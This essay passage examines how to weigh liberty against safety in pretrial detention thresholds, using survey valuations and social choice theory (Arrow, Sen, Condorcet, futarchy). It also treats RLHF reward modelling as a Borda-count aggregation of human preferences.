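For a serious assault, h is 30, so a two-week detention requires a risk of about 47%, and a month requires certainty. For a robbery, h is 3, so one day in jail requires a risk of 33%, and preventing one robbery can't justify more than three days. A month in jail would be justified only if it prevented at least ten robberies or thirty burglaries.

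Real defendants' risks are far below these levels. The highest-risk COMPAS group had a violent rearrest rate of 2.5% a month, so jailing the whole group for a month would do forty times as much harm as it prevented, if each offence was as bad as a serious assault. The defendants whom the Public Safety Assessment flagged for violence had a rate of 8.6% over six months, and jailing them for that long would do about seventy times as much harm as it prevented. Shorter detentions do not improve the ratio if the risk is spread evenly over time, because the probability of an offence falls along with the length of detention. They help only when the danger is concentrated in a few days. Rearrest rates understate the risk because police fail to solve many crimes, but the true rate in the COMPAS group would have to be forty times the recorded one to justify a month in jail.

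A more serious gap is that the survey left out murder, rape and domestic violence. Stevenson and Mayson did not expect the method to work for these crimes, since almost anyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. If a killing counts as 40 years in jail, or 480 months, a murder risk of only about 0.2% would justify a month's detention. For the COMPAS group as a whole, detention would prevent as much harm as it caused if about one in twelve of the violent offences it prevented were killings and the rest were serious assaults. The survey's conclusion is therefore strongest for defendants whose likely crimes are burglary, robbery or assault, and weaker where there is a real chance of a killing.

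The choice of method can also decide whether detention ever passes the test. Mayson's dollar calculation, which gave a threshold of about 34% for aggravated assault, used a value of only about $1,050 for 90 days of freedom. The median survey respondent considered 90 days in jail as bad as three serious assaults. At Mayson's cost per assault, that comes to roughly $359,000, more than 300 times as much.

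### The spread behind the median

Two other legal scholars, Bambauer and Roth (2021), independently developed nearly the same survey in *From Damage Caps to Decarceration* to find out when a prison sentence is out of proportion to the harm of a crime. They first gave each respondent an account of daily life in prison, either in writing or in a three-minute video that a prisoner had secretly filmed in Florida. Each respondent then read about one of four crimes and stated the longest time they would spend in prison to prevent it from happening to them. Of 1,200 responses, 641 were usable, because nearly half failed an attention check. They present the survey as a proof of concept.

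| Crime | Median | 75th percentile | 5th to 95th percentile | Would serve less than a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punch to the eye, leaving a bruise | 10 minutes | 5 days | none to 10 months | 61% |
| Attack with a baseball bat, serious injury | 1 month | 6 months | none to 31 months | 23% |
| Burglary while the resident is at work | none | 2 days | none to 5 months | 67% |
| Burglary while the resident is in the backyard | 1 hour | 3 days | none to 6 months | 59% |

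The median answer for a serious assault is a month in both surveys, even though the researchers phrased the question very differently. But individual answers vary widely. For a month's detention to prevent an attack like the one with the bat, the median answer implies a threshold of 100%, the answer at the 75th percentile implies about 17%, and the answer at the 95th implies about 3%. Respondents who would serve no time would never accept detention for this purpose. An official who wanted a single exchange rate could use these data to defend almost any threshold above 3%.

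Even so, the data may be enough to decide some policies. The 3% threshold, from people who dread assault far more than most, is still slightly above the COMPAS group's 2.5% monthly risk. If that recorded risk is accurate, about 95% of respondents gave answers that would rule out jailing the group for a month. But if police made an arrest for only half of these crimes, the actual risk would exceed the 3% threshold.

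A median can also hide two opposed camps. Bambauer and Roth describe a 2015 study by Nicholas Scurich that divided people by whether they thought it worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one. Among those who thought convicting the innocent was worse, the median respondent would rather be violently assaulted five times than spend one day in prison. Among those who thought acquitting the guilty was worse, the median respondent would spend thirty days in prison to avoid one assault. The two rates differ by a factor of 150, and a number halfway between them would represent neither group.

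The surveys had different results on gender. Women in Bambauer and Roth's sample were more willing than men to suffer a crime, even a serious assault, and less willing to go to prison. Bambauer and Roth suggest that separation from children may be one reason. Stevenson and Mayson found no such difference.

### General questions and specific liberties

Both surveys concern only freedom from jail, and polls about liberty in general give different results. In the National Civil Liberties Survey, conducted between November 2001 and January 2002, soon after the September 11 attacks, about 1,400 Americans had to choose between civil liberties and security, with no middle option. They chose first in general terms and then on eight particular issues.

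| Issue | Chose security |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent protest | 10% |
| Racial profiling | 18% |
| Search and seizure | 25% |
| Wiretapping | 35% |
| *Civil liberties in general* | *45%* |
| Detaining noncitizens | 49% |
| National identity cards | 54% |
| Teachers criticizing American policy | 62% |
| Guilt by association | 72% |

On the general question, 45% of respondents chose security, but support for security ranged from 10% to 72% on questions about specific liberties. A person's general answer only modestly predicted their specific ones, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.26 (1 would be a perfect match). Fewer than 1% of respondents chose security on every issue, and only 8% chose liberty on every issue.

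Respondents could reasonably accept identity cards and still defend the right to protest, because the two measures take away different things and may prevent different amounts of harm. If so, there is no single rate at which people trade liberty for safety, and a city could not use the 45% from the general question to set rules for both wiretaps and jail. It would need to ask about each power separately and say how much safety that power is likely to add, which the 2001 questions did not do. Their percentages show how many people chose each side, but not how much liberty those who chose security would give up to prevent one attack.

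The wording of a question can change the answer. In April 1995, a Los Angeles Times poll asked Americans whether they would give up some civil liberties "if that were necessary to curb terrorism", and 57% said they would. In the same month, Gallup asked about more government surveillance of citizens as a way to reduce attacks, and 62% said it went too far. The first question presupposes that the sacrifice is necessary, which is usually the point in dispute, while the second lets people judge whether a specific power is worthwhile. Deliberation may reduce such effects, but a designer who bases a weight on a poll also builds the assumptions in its wording into the system.

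### Fear of jail and views about policy

An objection to relative harm valuation is that it measures what people fear for themselves, while a threshold should reflect what they think is just. Someone who dreads jail may still believe the state should lock up a dangerous stranger, and someone who thinks they could easily bear a month in jail may still believe the state must never jail anyone based on a prediction.

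People sound more worried about crime when pollsters ask about policy. In a telephone poll of 1,215 American adults for Pew Charitable Trusts (2018), 94% were at least somewhat concerned that a defendant released before trial would assault someone, and 75% were very concerned, according to *Americans Favor Expanded Pretrial Release, Limited Use of Jail*. Only 36% worried that one would use marijuana. YouGov's *The public give tougher sentences than the justice system* reports that 64% of people in Britain consider criminal sentences too lenient and 3% too harsh. The British poll concerns convicted people, so it does not contradict the American surveys, but it suggests that people may find prison unbearable for themselves and sentences too short for others.

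Policy polls have the opposite weakness, since respondents can demand safety without imagining that they will lose any liberty themselves. Stevenson and Mayson worded their questions in the first person to prevent this. That choice also fits their reading of American law, under which a court must weigh harm against harm and count the detainee's suffering in full. A measure of how bad jail feels is the right kind of evidence for that test, but the objection still holds outside that test. Stevenson and Mayson concede that it can seem unjust to give an arrested person's welfare the same weight as that of someone that person is credibly accused of threatening.

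The survey answers also don't measure how a policy distributes harm. Suppose a city jails ten young men for a month each and thereby prevents twelve serious assaults. By the median answer, twelve assaults outweigh ten months in jail, so the policy passes. But only the ten men go to jail, while people across the city benefit. Each survey respondent imagines suffering either harm, as if everyone ran a similar risk of both. Waldron's objection to balancing, that one group may be giving up another group's liberty, applies to this method too.

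Opinion can differ by race and ethnicity. In the 2001 survey, African Americans chose liberty on an average of 67% of the specific issues, compared with 58% for whites and 54% for Latinos. A system that used the overall average would mostly reflect the views of the white majority, even for powers that affect a minority more.

Using a different rate for each group would create its own injustice. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, the four researchers behind the two surveys ask whose perceptions should count and how far a valuation should allow for differences between people. If a court used each group's own estimate of the harm of jail, it would set a lower risk threshold for jailing defendants from groups that feared jail less, so people who had grown used to jail would get less protection from it. A common rate avoids this, although it understates the harm to a defendant who would lose a job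 or custody of a child. The researchers also note that the method omits harm to families and neighbourhoods, and that people may be poor at imagining being jailed or being a victim of crime.

### Inferring the weights from past decisions

Officials could avoid these problems with survey questions by studying what governments have done. Three economists have developed a way to do so for programmes that rank people for a benefit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, start from the fact that a programme may put one family ahead of another for two different reasons. The family may gain more from the benefit, or the programme may care more about that family's welfare. Their model describes the social value of helping family i as

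w_i × (b_1 × g_i1 + b_2 × g_i2 + … + a).

Here g_i1, g_i2 and so on are the family's gains on outcomes such as health and schooling, b_1 and b_2 are the weights on those outcomes, and a is a fixed value for giving the benefit at all. The weight on the family is w_i.

The economists first estimate the gains, ideally from a randomized trial. They then search for the weights that make the programme's actual ranking most likely. Suppose there is only one outcome and no fixed value, and a programme ranks family A above family B when A would gain four units and B would gain one. That ranking is consistent with any weight for A above a quarter of B's, so it does not prove that the programme favours A. Thousands of such comparisons narrow down the weights.

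The economists tested the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997. Its staggered introduction across 506 villages provided the randomized trial. The programme's poverty score ranked indigenous households about 60% higher than others, according to VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), but these households also gained much more from the money. After accounting for this, the economists found no extra weight on indigenous welfare, and some evidence of a slightly lower weight. Yet the Mexicans they surveyed in 2023 wanted to favour indigenous households. The ranking alone would not have revealed this difference between the programme's implied values and the public's.

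A court could apply the same reasoning to its own past decisions. Suppose its judges jailed defendants from one neighbourhood once their risk reached 10%, but those from another only at 20%, for the same crime and the same length of detention. To justify this pattern, the court would have to value the first group's liberty half as much as the second's. A programmer who copied those weights into a tool would build the judges' bias into its rules.

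Removing the neighbourhood from the data would not solve the problem. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, an earlier version of the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) consider a racially biased policymaker. If the analyst's model leaves out race, the bias may appear as a preference about income, because income is correlated with race. They advise analysts to include any characteristic that might be a source of bias. They also warn that if a policymaker was wrong about who would benefit, that factual mistake will look like a value in the results. The method also assumes that outcomes missing from the model either did not change or did not matter to anyone. If the analyst of a bail system leaves out the harm to detainees' children, the calculation gives that harm no weight.

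Judges' incentives would also distort the weights. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face bad press or even lose office, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have done no harm. Weights inferred from these decisions would partly measure judges' fear of bad publicity. The calculation is also harder for courts than for PROGRESA, because an analyst cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released, and courts do not run randomized trials of jail.

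Police analysts already use weights that come from past policy. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index weights each crime by its starting-point sentence in official guidelines. Its creators wanted a measure that was democratic, reliable and cheap, according to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* Sentencing guidelines have some public authority, but they can differ widely from how people experience crime. Minnesota's guidelines recommend at least 74 months for an assault like the attack with the bat and 18 months for a burglary like the one in an empty house, a ratio of about four to one. At the 75th percentile in Bambauer and Roth's survey, respondents would serve six months to avoid the assault and two days to avoid the burglary, a ratio of ninety to one. An index based on Minnesota's guidelines would therefore give burglary more than twenty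 times as much weight, relative to assault, as those respondents did.

Inferred weights are more useful for criticizing an existing policy than for writing a new one. Suppose a court accepts the median view that a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, yet jails everyone in the highest-risk COMPAS group for a month to prevent violence. At the recorded 2.5% risk, this is justified only if the court counts a detainee's suffering at no more than one fortieth of a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts and the public do discount detainees' suffering in this way, without saying by how much.

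## Why individual rankings may not combine into one public ranking

Surveys and past decisions yield many exchange rates between liberty and safety, and the data do not show which one a government should use. Officials could instead ask citizens to rank the policies and then apply an aggregation rule, which turns many people's rankings into one collective choice. The most obvious rule, majority vote, can fail even when every citizen has a clear ranking and none is torn between conflicting values.

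### A cycle among three voters

Suppose three citizens vote on how a court should treat the defendants in its highest-risk group. The options are broad detention (B), electronic monitoring (M) and release (R).

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | M | R |
| 2 | M | R | B |
| 3 | R | B | M |

Three voters each have a consistent ranking of jail before trial, ankle monitoring, and release without restraint. Voter 1 fears violence and wants as much restraint as possible, so ranks jail first, monitoring second, and release last. Voter 2 likes monitoring best and thinks jail is worse than release. Voter 3 prefers release and ranks monitoring last because she expects courts to use it on thousands of people they would never have jailed.

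Voters 1 and 3 prefer B to M, voters 1 and 2 prefer M to R, and voters 2 and 3 prefer R to B, each a majority of two to one. Whichever policy the court adopts, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

A tool that gives each policy one score cannot reproduce these votes. B's score would have to be higher than M's, M's higher than R's, and R's higher than B's. A council could vote on the policies two at a time, but then the order of the votes decides the result. If the council starts with B against M, B wins and then loses to R. If it starts with M against R, the final winner is B, and if it starts with R against B, the final winner is M. An official who knows the rankings and controls the order can get any of the three.

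In a large electorate where every ranking of three options is equally likely, a cycle occurs only about 9% of the time, and real opinion is usually more orderly, which makes cycles rarer. The risk grows with the number of options. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain at large scale if preferences can take any form. The added risk matters more for a chatbot, which can choose among countless replies, than for a court choosing among three policies.

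### Arrow's theorem

The cycle might have been a defect of majority vote alone. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is more general. He asked whether any aggregation rule could meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule accepts any combination of consistent individual rankings.
2. It always returns a public ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
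3. If everybody prefers one option to another, the public ranking puts that option higher.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the public ranking follows whatever everyone else wants.
5. The public order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority vote fails the second. A rule that always copies voter 1's ranking fails the fourth. A points system, which gives each option more points the higher a voter places it, fails the fifth.

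The fifth condition, Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most disputed. It requires a court that compares detention with release to ignore where people rank monitoring. But a voter who ranks B-M-R accepts monitoring as a second choice, while a voter who ranks B-R-M ranks it last, and that difference seems relevant when monitoring is an option. The political scientist Gerry Mackie illustrates this with the 2000 American presidential election, where Arrow's condition treats voters' opinions of Ralph Nader as irrelevant to the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore, though Nader was on the ballot. The best argument for the condition is that rules that violate it tend to reward people for lying about their preferences.

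Arrow also allowed his rules to use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Voter 1 may think detention slightly better than monitoring, and voter 2 may think detention a catastrophe, but their rankings do not record how strongly each voter prefers one option to the other.

### Sen's paradox and personal matters

Economists call the third condition, respect for unanimous preferences, the Pareto principle. Sen (1970), in *The impossibility of a Paretian liberal*, proved that it can conflict with even a small amount of personal liberty. His liberty condition requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. For example, he wrote that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most of the community would prefer to see them white.

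Suppose a city has one spare safety tracker, which reports its wearer's location to the police, and offers it to two neighbours. Carla dislikes police tracking and would prefer that nobody wore it, but she would rather wear it herself than have careless Dev give away his movements. Dev wants the protection, but he thinks Carla needs it more because she walks home late. His ranking is Carla, then himself, then nobody.

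- Whether Carla wears the tracker or nobody does is Carla's business, so "nobody" ranks above "Carla".
- Whether Dev wears it or nobody does is Dev's business, so "Dev" ranks above "nobody".
- Both of them prefer that Carla wear it rather than Dev, so "Carla" ranks above "Dev".

The three judgments form a cycle. If the city respects both people's rights, Dev ends up with the tracker, although both would prefer Carla to have it. Sen's own example has the same structure, with a prudish person, a lewd person and a single copy of a novel.

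"Liberty" here means control over personal matters, such as the colour of one's walls or whether one sleeps on one's back. Sen chose a liberty so modest that hardly anyone would deny it. Freedom from jail is different, because potential victims have a stake in whether a court releases a defendant, and nobody proposes to let the defendant decide alone. The paradox applies to a system that must both protect a private sphere and adopt any change that everyone prefers, since these two rules sometimes conflict. It therefore does not prove that bail policy must sacrifice either liberty or safety. In the tracker case, the second rule looks weaker, because the unanimous preference depends partly on what each neighbour wants for the other's life. Carla and Dev could still decide between themselves that she will wear it.

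### Votes on reasons and votes on results

Public decisions usually need reasons, and combining people's reasons raises a separate problem. Suppose three judges vote in a case where the law lets the court detain a defendant only if the defendant is dangerous and no milder measure would control the danger.

| Judge | Dangerous? | Milder measures inadequate? | Detain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
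| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet the majority accepts both grounds for detention and rejects detention. The court will detain if it counts votes on the grounds and release if it counts votes on the result. The table adapts a breach-of-contract case that List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, took from earlier legal scholarship. List and Pettit also describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But every employee votes against buying it, because each rejects a different one of the three grounds.

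The problem provably extends beyond majority vote. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all members alike, decide every question by the same rule, and always produce consistent public judgments. A group must sometimes overrule its members on some question or contradict itself. The questions can arise at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then face a vote in September on whether to cut other spending.

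An agency might poll residents on each part of a bail policy, such as how much danger is too much and whether monitors are adequate, and have software compute the policy from the majority answers. Most residents could oppose the resulting policy, and the agency could easily fail to notice. When detention requires several grounds together, counting votes on detention itself is safer for the defendant than counting votes on each ground. Anyone who votes to detain accepts every ground, so a majority for detention guarantees a majority for each ground, but a majority for each ground does not guarantee a majority for detention. The drawback is that a court may release someone without being able to name a ground that the majority rejected.

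### When the options lie on one line

The policies can be ordered by how much they restrict a defendant, from R through M to B. The voting cycle depended on voter 3, who preferred both extremes to the middle. If she ranked the policies R-M-B instead, M would beat both B and R by two to one, and there would be no cycle.

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that majority vote always gives a ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on one line and each person has a favourite, with support falling off on both sides of it. The median voter's favourite comes first in the ranking. It beats any milder option because the median voter prefers it, as does everyone whose favourite is stricter, since the milder option is further from their favourite in the same direction. Together they form a majority.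 The same argument works against any stricter option.

This reply is strong for bail, because a detention threshold is a point on a line. Someone who weighs the harm of detention against the harm of crime has a favourite threshold, her own D/H. A lower threshold jails people whose detention she considers a net loss, and a higher one releases people whose detention she considers worthwhile. Her support therefore falls as the threshold moves away from her favourite in either direction, provided there are defendants at every level of risk. If five such people favour thresholds of 3%, 10%, 17%, 50% and 100%, the median, 17%, beats every other threshold in a majority vote. They don't need to agree on how to weigh the two harms, and none of them gains by exaggerating. If the person who favours 3% pretends to want 1%, the median is still 17%.

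List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that a similar condition avoids the problem of reasons and results. Majority judgments stay consistent if people can be arranged in a single row so that, on every question, those who say yes stand at one end and those who say no at the other. There is also some evidence that discussion brings a group's preferences closer to lining up on one dimension.

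The median is not always a compromise. If 51 people want a threshold of 3% and 49 want 100%, the median is 3%, with no concession to the 49. The larger problem is that policies often differ in more than one way. For example, a court may also have to decide how far to correct a racial gap in detention rates. Suppose voters rate policies from 0 to 10 on how readily the court detains and on how strongly it corrects the gap. Voter 1 wants (2, 2), voter 2 wants (8, 2) and voter 3 wants (5, 8), and each prefers the policy closer to their ideal. The table gives the squared distance from each voter's ideal, so lower is better.

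| Policy (detention, correction) | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (5, 4) | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Y (5, 3) | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Z (4, 4) | 8 | 20 | 17 |

Y beats X with the votes of voters 1 and 2, Z beats Y with those of 1 and 3, and X beats Z with those of 2 and 3, so each option loses to another. This happens even though everyone's preferences are single-peaked on each dimension alone. Taking the median on each dimension separately doesn't help, because the result, (5, 2), loses to (4, 3) by two votes to one. The council could still settle on (5, 2) by voting on one dimension at a time, but only because that procedure keeps (4, 3) from coming to a vote.

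McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when policies differ along several dimensions, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. Someone who controls the agenda could steer voters to a policy that they all like less than an available alternative.

In practice the danger is smaller than the theorem suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller studied the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the voters into equal halves. Controlling the outcome through the agenda gets harder as the yolk gets smaller, and votes move towards the centre much more easily than away from it. A council voting on detention and racial disparity would therefore probably end up near the middle, though the exact point could depend on who wrote the agenda.

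### Pooled ratings as a voting rule

Developers of AI language models already combine many people's preferences, often without describing the process as a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a score s, so that the scores predict the choices. The usual formula predicts that the share of people who prefer response a to response b is

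1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b)).

Finally they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this method ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. When the scores fit the data best, the formula's predicted average share of wins for each response equals its actual share. Since the formula predicts more wins for a higher score, responses with more wins get higher scores.

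Borda count and majority vote can disagree. Suppose three raters rank three bail policies B, M, R, from best to worst, and two rank them M, R, B. Majority vote picks B, which three of the five raters put first. Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, picks M by seven points to B's six.

| Policy | Contests won by majority | Borda points | Average share preferring it |
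|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| M | 1 | 7 | 70% |
| R | 0 | 2 | 20% |

Detention beats each of the other options by three to two, so it wins under majority rule. Monitoring wins under Borda count, because nobody ranks it last. A reward model that fitted these raters' choices would give monitoring the highest score. Monitoring may well be the better result, since Borda count favours options with broad acceptance, though critics say it favours bland ones.

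It also gives raters a reason to lie. If two of the three supporters of detention falsely rank monitoring last, detention wins by six points to five. The public order of detention and monitoring has reversed even though no rater changed the order of those two, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

The method also does not measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly wealthy users, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, even though it would help poor students greatly and bother the others only slightly. In the same way, a majority that never expects to face jail could outvote a small group that does. Collecting more comparisons would not solve this, because comparisons alone are not always enough to determine which option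 does the most good on average.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens under more realistic conditions. Many developers first replace the ratings on each pair with the majority's choice. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts majority contests won, and in the example above it changes the winner from monitoring to detention. Training also follows the majority when each pair has only one rater, but that majority is a single person's opinion.

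Real reward models must also score responses they have never seen, so they link the scores of similar responses. Halpern and colleagues report that such a model can rank one response below another even when every rater preferred the first, a failure that neither majority vote nor pure Borda count allows. Near-duplicate responses can also change the winner under Borda count. If five raters rank detention first, monitoring second and release third, and two rank monitoring first, release second and detention third, detention beats monitoring by ten points to nine. If a second version of release, with text-message reminders, is added and everyone ranks it just below the original, monitoring beats detention by sixteen points to fifteen. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this can happen often.

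Researchers have proposed several repairs. One gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. Another resolves cycles with a lottery over the options, with the odds set so that no rival option beats the lottery on average. In the three-voter cycle, it picks each policy a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, on one standard model of how raters choose, no other method has a smaller worst-case loss of average welfare. A lottery suits a chatbot better than a court, where two defendants with the same risk could get different treatment by chance.

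*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes that designers state how a model affects each person's welfare and maximize the total, with optional limits on the harm to any individual or group. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) tries to satisfy conditions like Arrow's within standard training. Under these methods, someone still has to choose the aggregation rule, but does so deliberately.

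### What the theorems rule out

Under Arrow's theorem, no rule can use only rankings, accept every possible combination of them, and always return a full public ranking that satisfies his other three conditions. A government that gives up any of these requirements has procedures to choose from. The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, so a legislature can put a proposed threshold to a majority vote against the existing one, though whoever drafts the proposal then has considerable power. If voters care only about the threshold, the government can use the median of their preferred thresholds. If it is willing to give up the independence condition, it can use the Borda count.

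People can also supply more than a ranking. Suppose the three voters in the original cycle grade each policy.

| | B | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | excellent | good | poor |
| Voter 2 | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| Voter 3 | acceptable | poor | excellent |
| Median grade | acceptable | good | acceptable |

The rankings are the same as before, but monitoring now wins because voter 1 thinks it is good, not just better than release. Choosing by the median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged this possibility late in life. This depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards are very different, an impossibility theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

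Measuring harm in days of jail adds a common unit, but this helps only if a day in jail is about as bad for one person as for another. Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels is not enough to escape the impossibility unless one can also compare those feelings between people.

The other theorems are equally specific. Sen's shows that a system cannot guarantee both to protect a private sphere and to follow every unanimous preference. List and Pettit's shows that deciding every linked question by the same procedure risks contradiction, so a court should announce beforehand whether it will count votes on the grounds or on the result. McKelvey's shows that a majority may not have one favourite policy when the choice has several dimensions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for AI training,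 where the options and the data differ from those in his model.

Several reasonable procedures exist, but they can pick different winners from the same rankings, as when majority rule chose detention and Borda count chose monitoring. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes juries of models that vote. It argues that an explicit rule lets people audit and dispute the result, while a single model trained on pooled ratings hides the rule. For a bail system, officials should publish the rule before they collect the rankings, so that nobody can choose a rule to get the winner they want.

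## Letting elected bodies set the ends and the machine choose the means

A legislature with an agreed voting rule still has to decide what to vote on. It could vote on every policy, as the county council did with detention, monitoring and release, or it could vote only on goals and leave a machine to find the policies that best achieve them. People who want government to be both automated and democratic most often propose the second option, because it seems to give the moral questions to voters and the factual ones to software.

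### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, designed a whole form of government on this principle and named it futarchy. Its machine is a betting market:

1. Elected representatives write a formula for national welfare, and agencies measure the result afterwards. The formula might start with national income and add lifespan, leisure and the state of the environment.
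2. Anyone can propose a policy for a fee. Hanson suggests $100,000, which the proposer gets back ten times over if the policy passes.
3. Traders buy and sell an asset that pays more the higher measured welfare turns out to be. They do this in two markets. One cancels all its trades unless the government adopts the policy, and the other cancels them if it does.
4. If the price is clearly higher in the market that assumes adoption, the policy becomes law.
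5. A further market can veto the policy by predicting that it will lower welfare as representatives will define it a year later. This protects against mistakes in the formula that nobody has fixed yet.

Suppose a county council starts its welfare score at 1,000 points and subtracts 10 for each serious crime and 1 for each month-long detention. The asset pays a dollar per point. Under the current bail rule, traders expect 25 crimes and 140 detentions, so the asset sells for $610. Someone proposes supervising some defendants instead of jailing them. Traders expect this policy to lead to 28 crimes and 80 detentions, so the asset sells for $640 in the other market, and the policy passes. If the council had subtracted 30 points for each crime, the prices would have been $110 and $80, and the policy would have failed. The traders' forecasts are the same in both cases, so the different result comes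 entirely from the weight the council gave to crime.

Hanson would protect basic rights by giving violations a large negative weight or by letting courts strike down policies. The court veto is the stronger safeguard, because a large enough gain in welfare can outweigh any finite penalty but not a veto.

Robin Hanson's case for markets rests on their forecasting record. For example, betting markets beat the major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on American presidential elections. But those markets predicted events that did not depend on their prices, whereas futarchy uses prices to choose policies.

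In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this difference ruins the method. Prices in a market conditional on adoption reflect everything that tends to accompany adoption, as well as the policy's effects. Suppose traders think the council will adopt supervised release only if crime is already falling. The asset will then sell for more in the market conditional on adoption, even if supervised release has no effect on crime.

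Dynomight's clearest example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other gets a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get the money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, people bid B far above A until he revealed which type of coin B was.

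Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that these prices are badly biased. He argues that the bias arises when new information arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision, and that it disappears if the decision immediately follows the price. He would announce the time of each decision just beforehand and let insiders trade. Where the right moment is uncertain, he would open a new market at each step, with "wait" as one of the options. Making some decisions at random would also work, but a county would then sometimes adopt a policy that traders expected to do harm. Dynomight agrees that remedies exist but says that each has drawbacks.

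Hanson's reply is convincing when the market makes the decision by itself at a fixed moment. It is much weaker when a council takes the prices as advice and debates them for a month, because new information will arrive during that month. A cautious government would start by using the market for advice, which is the less reliable version.

Even with accurate prices, traders would profit from *measured* welfare, which can differ from real welfare. If a policy discouraged victims from reporting crimes, the county's score would rise. Hanson acknowledges that his system would enlarge any gap between the two that a policy could exploit. He would have several independent agencies collect the data and use the median of their figures. He correctly adds that every government that relies on crude statistics faces this risk, but futarchy would also let traders profit from it.

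Changing the formula also makes more work for agencies. Every bet refers to the definition of welfare in force when the traders made it, so agencies must keep measuring by old definitions until those bets pay out. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson treats this as a reason to limit how often the definition changes, but a public whose priorities are shifting would want to change it more often. He also lists ways to choose the formula without a legislature. One is to show random citizens pairs of outcomes and fit a function to their choices, much as AI developers fit reward models. As with pooled ratings, the choice of aggregation rule can then change which outcome wins.

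### Goals and instruments at central banks

No country has adopted futarchy, but many have split ends from means in monetary policy. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A bank with goal independence sets the final aims of monetary policy, such as how much price stability matters compared with stable output. A bank with instrument independence chooses how to reach its aims, for example by raising interest rates. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence. According to *Central Bank Independence* (2017), by the bank's former governor Don Brash, a 1989 law required the finance minister and the governor to agree on an inflation target, and the bank was then completely free to choose how to meet it.

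Debelle and Fischer thought that governments should set the central bank's goal because fighting inflation reduces output. In the early 1980s the United States lost output worth about 16% of a year's GDP while inflation fell by 8.8 percentage points, or 1.8% of GDP per point. West Germany, whose central bank was known for its independence, lost about 21% while inflation fell by 6 points, or 3.6% per point. Debelle and Fischer concluded that a bank isolated from politics should not choose the trade-off between output and stable prices, since it would tend to care too much about inflation. Their evidence is limited, because they found no such trade-off when they compared a larger group of countries. They did find that inflation was lower where the law named price stability as a goal and where the bank controlled its own instruments.

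An inflation target is easier to state than an exchange rate between liberty and safety. A 2% target specifies a level for one outcome, and regular statistics show whether the central bank has missed it. A court can count the people it detains, but it cannot observe the crimes they would have committed if released. Rising prices affect nearly everyone, while a detention threshold takes freedom from a few people who have rights against the majority. Many economists also believe that low inflation does not reduce output in the long run, so a legislature can set the target without saying how many jobs it would give up, but it cannot set a detention threshold without deciding how much liberty to give up for safety.

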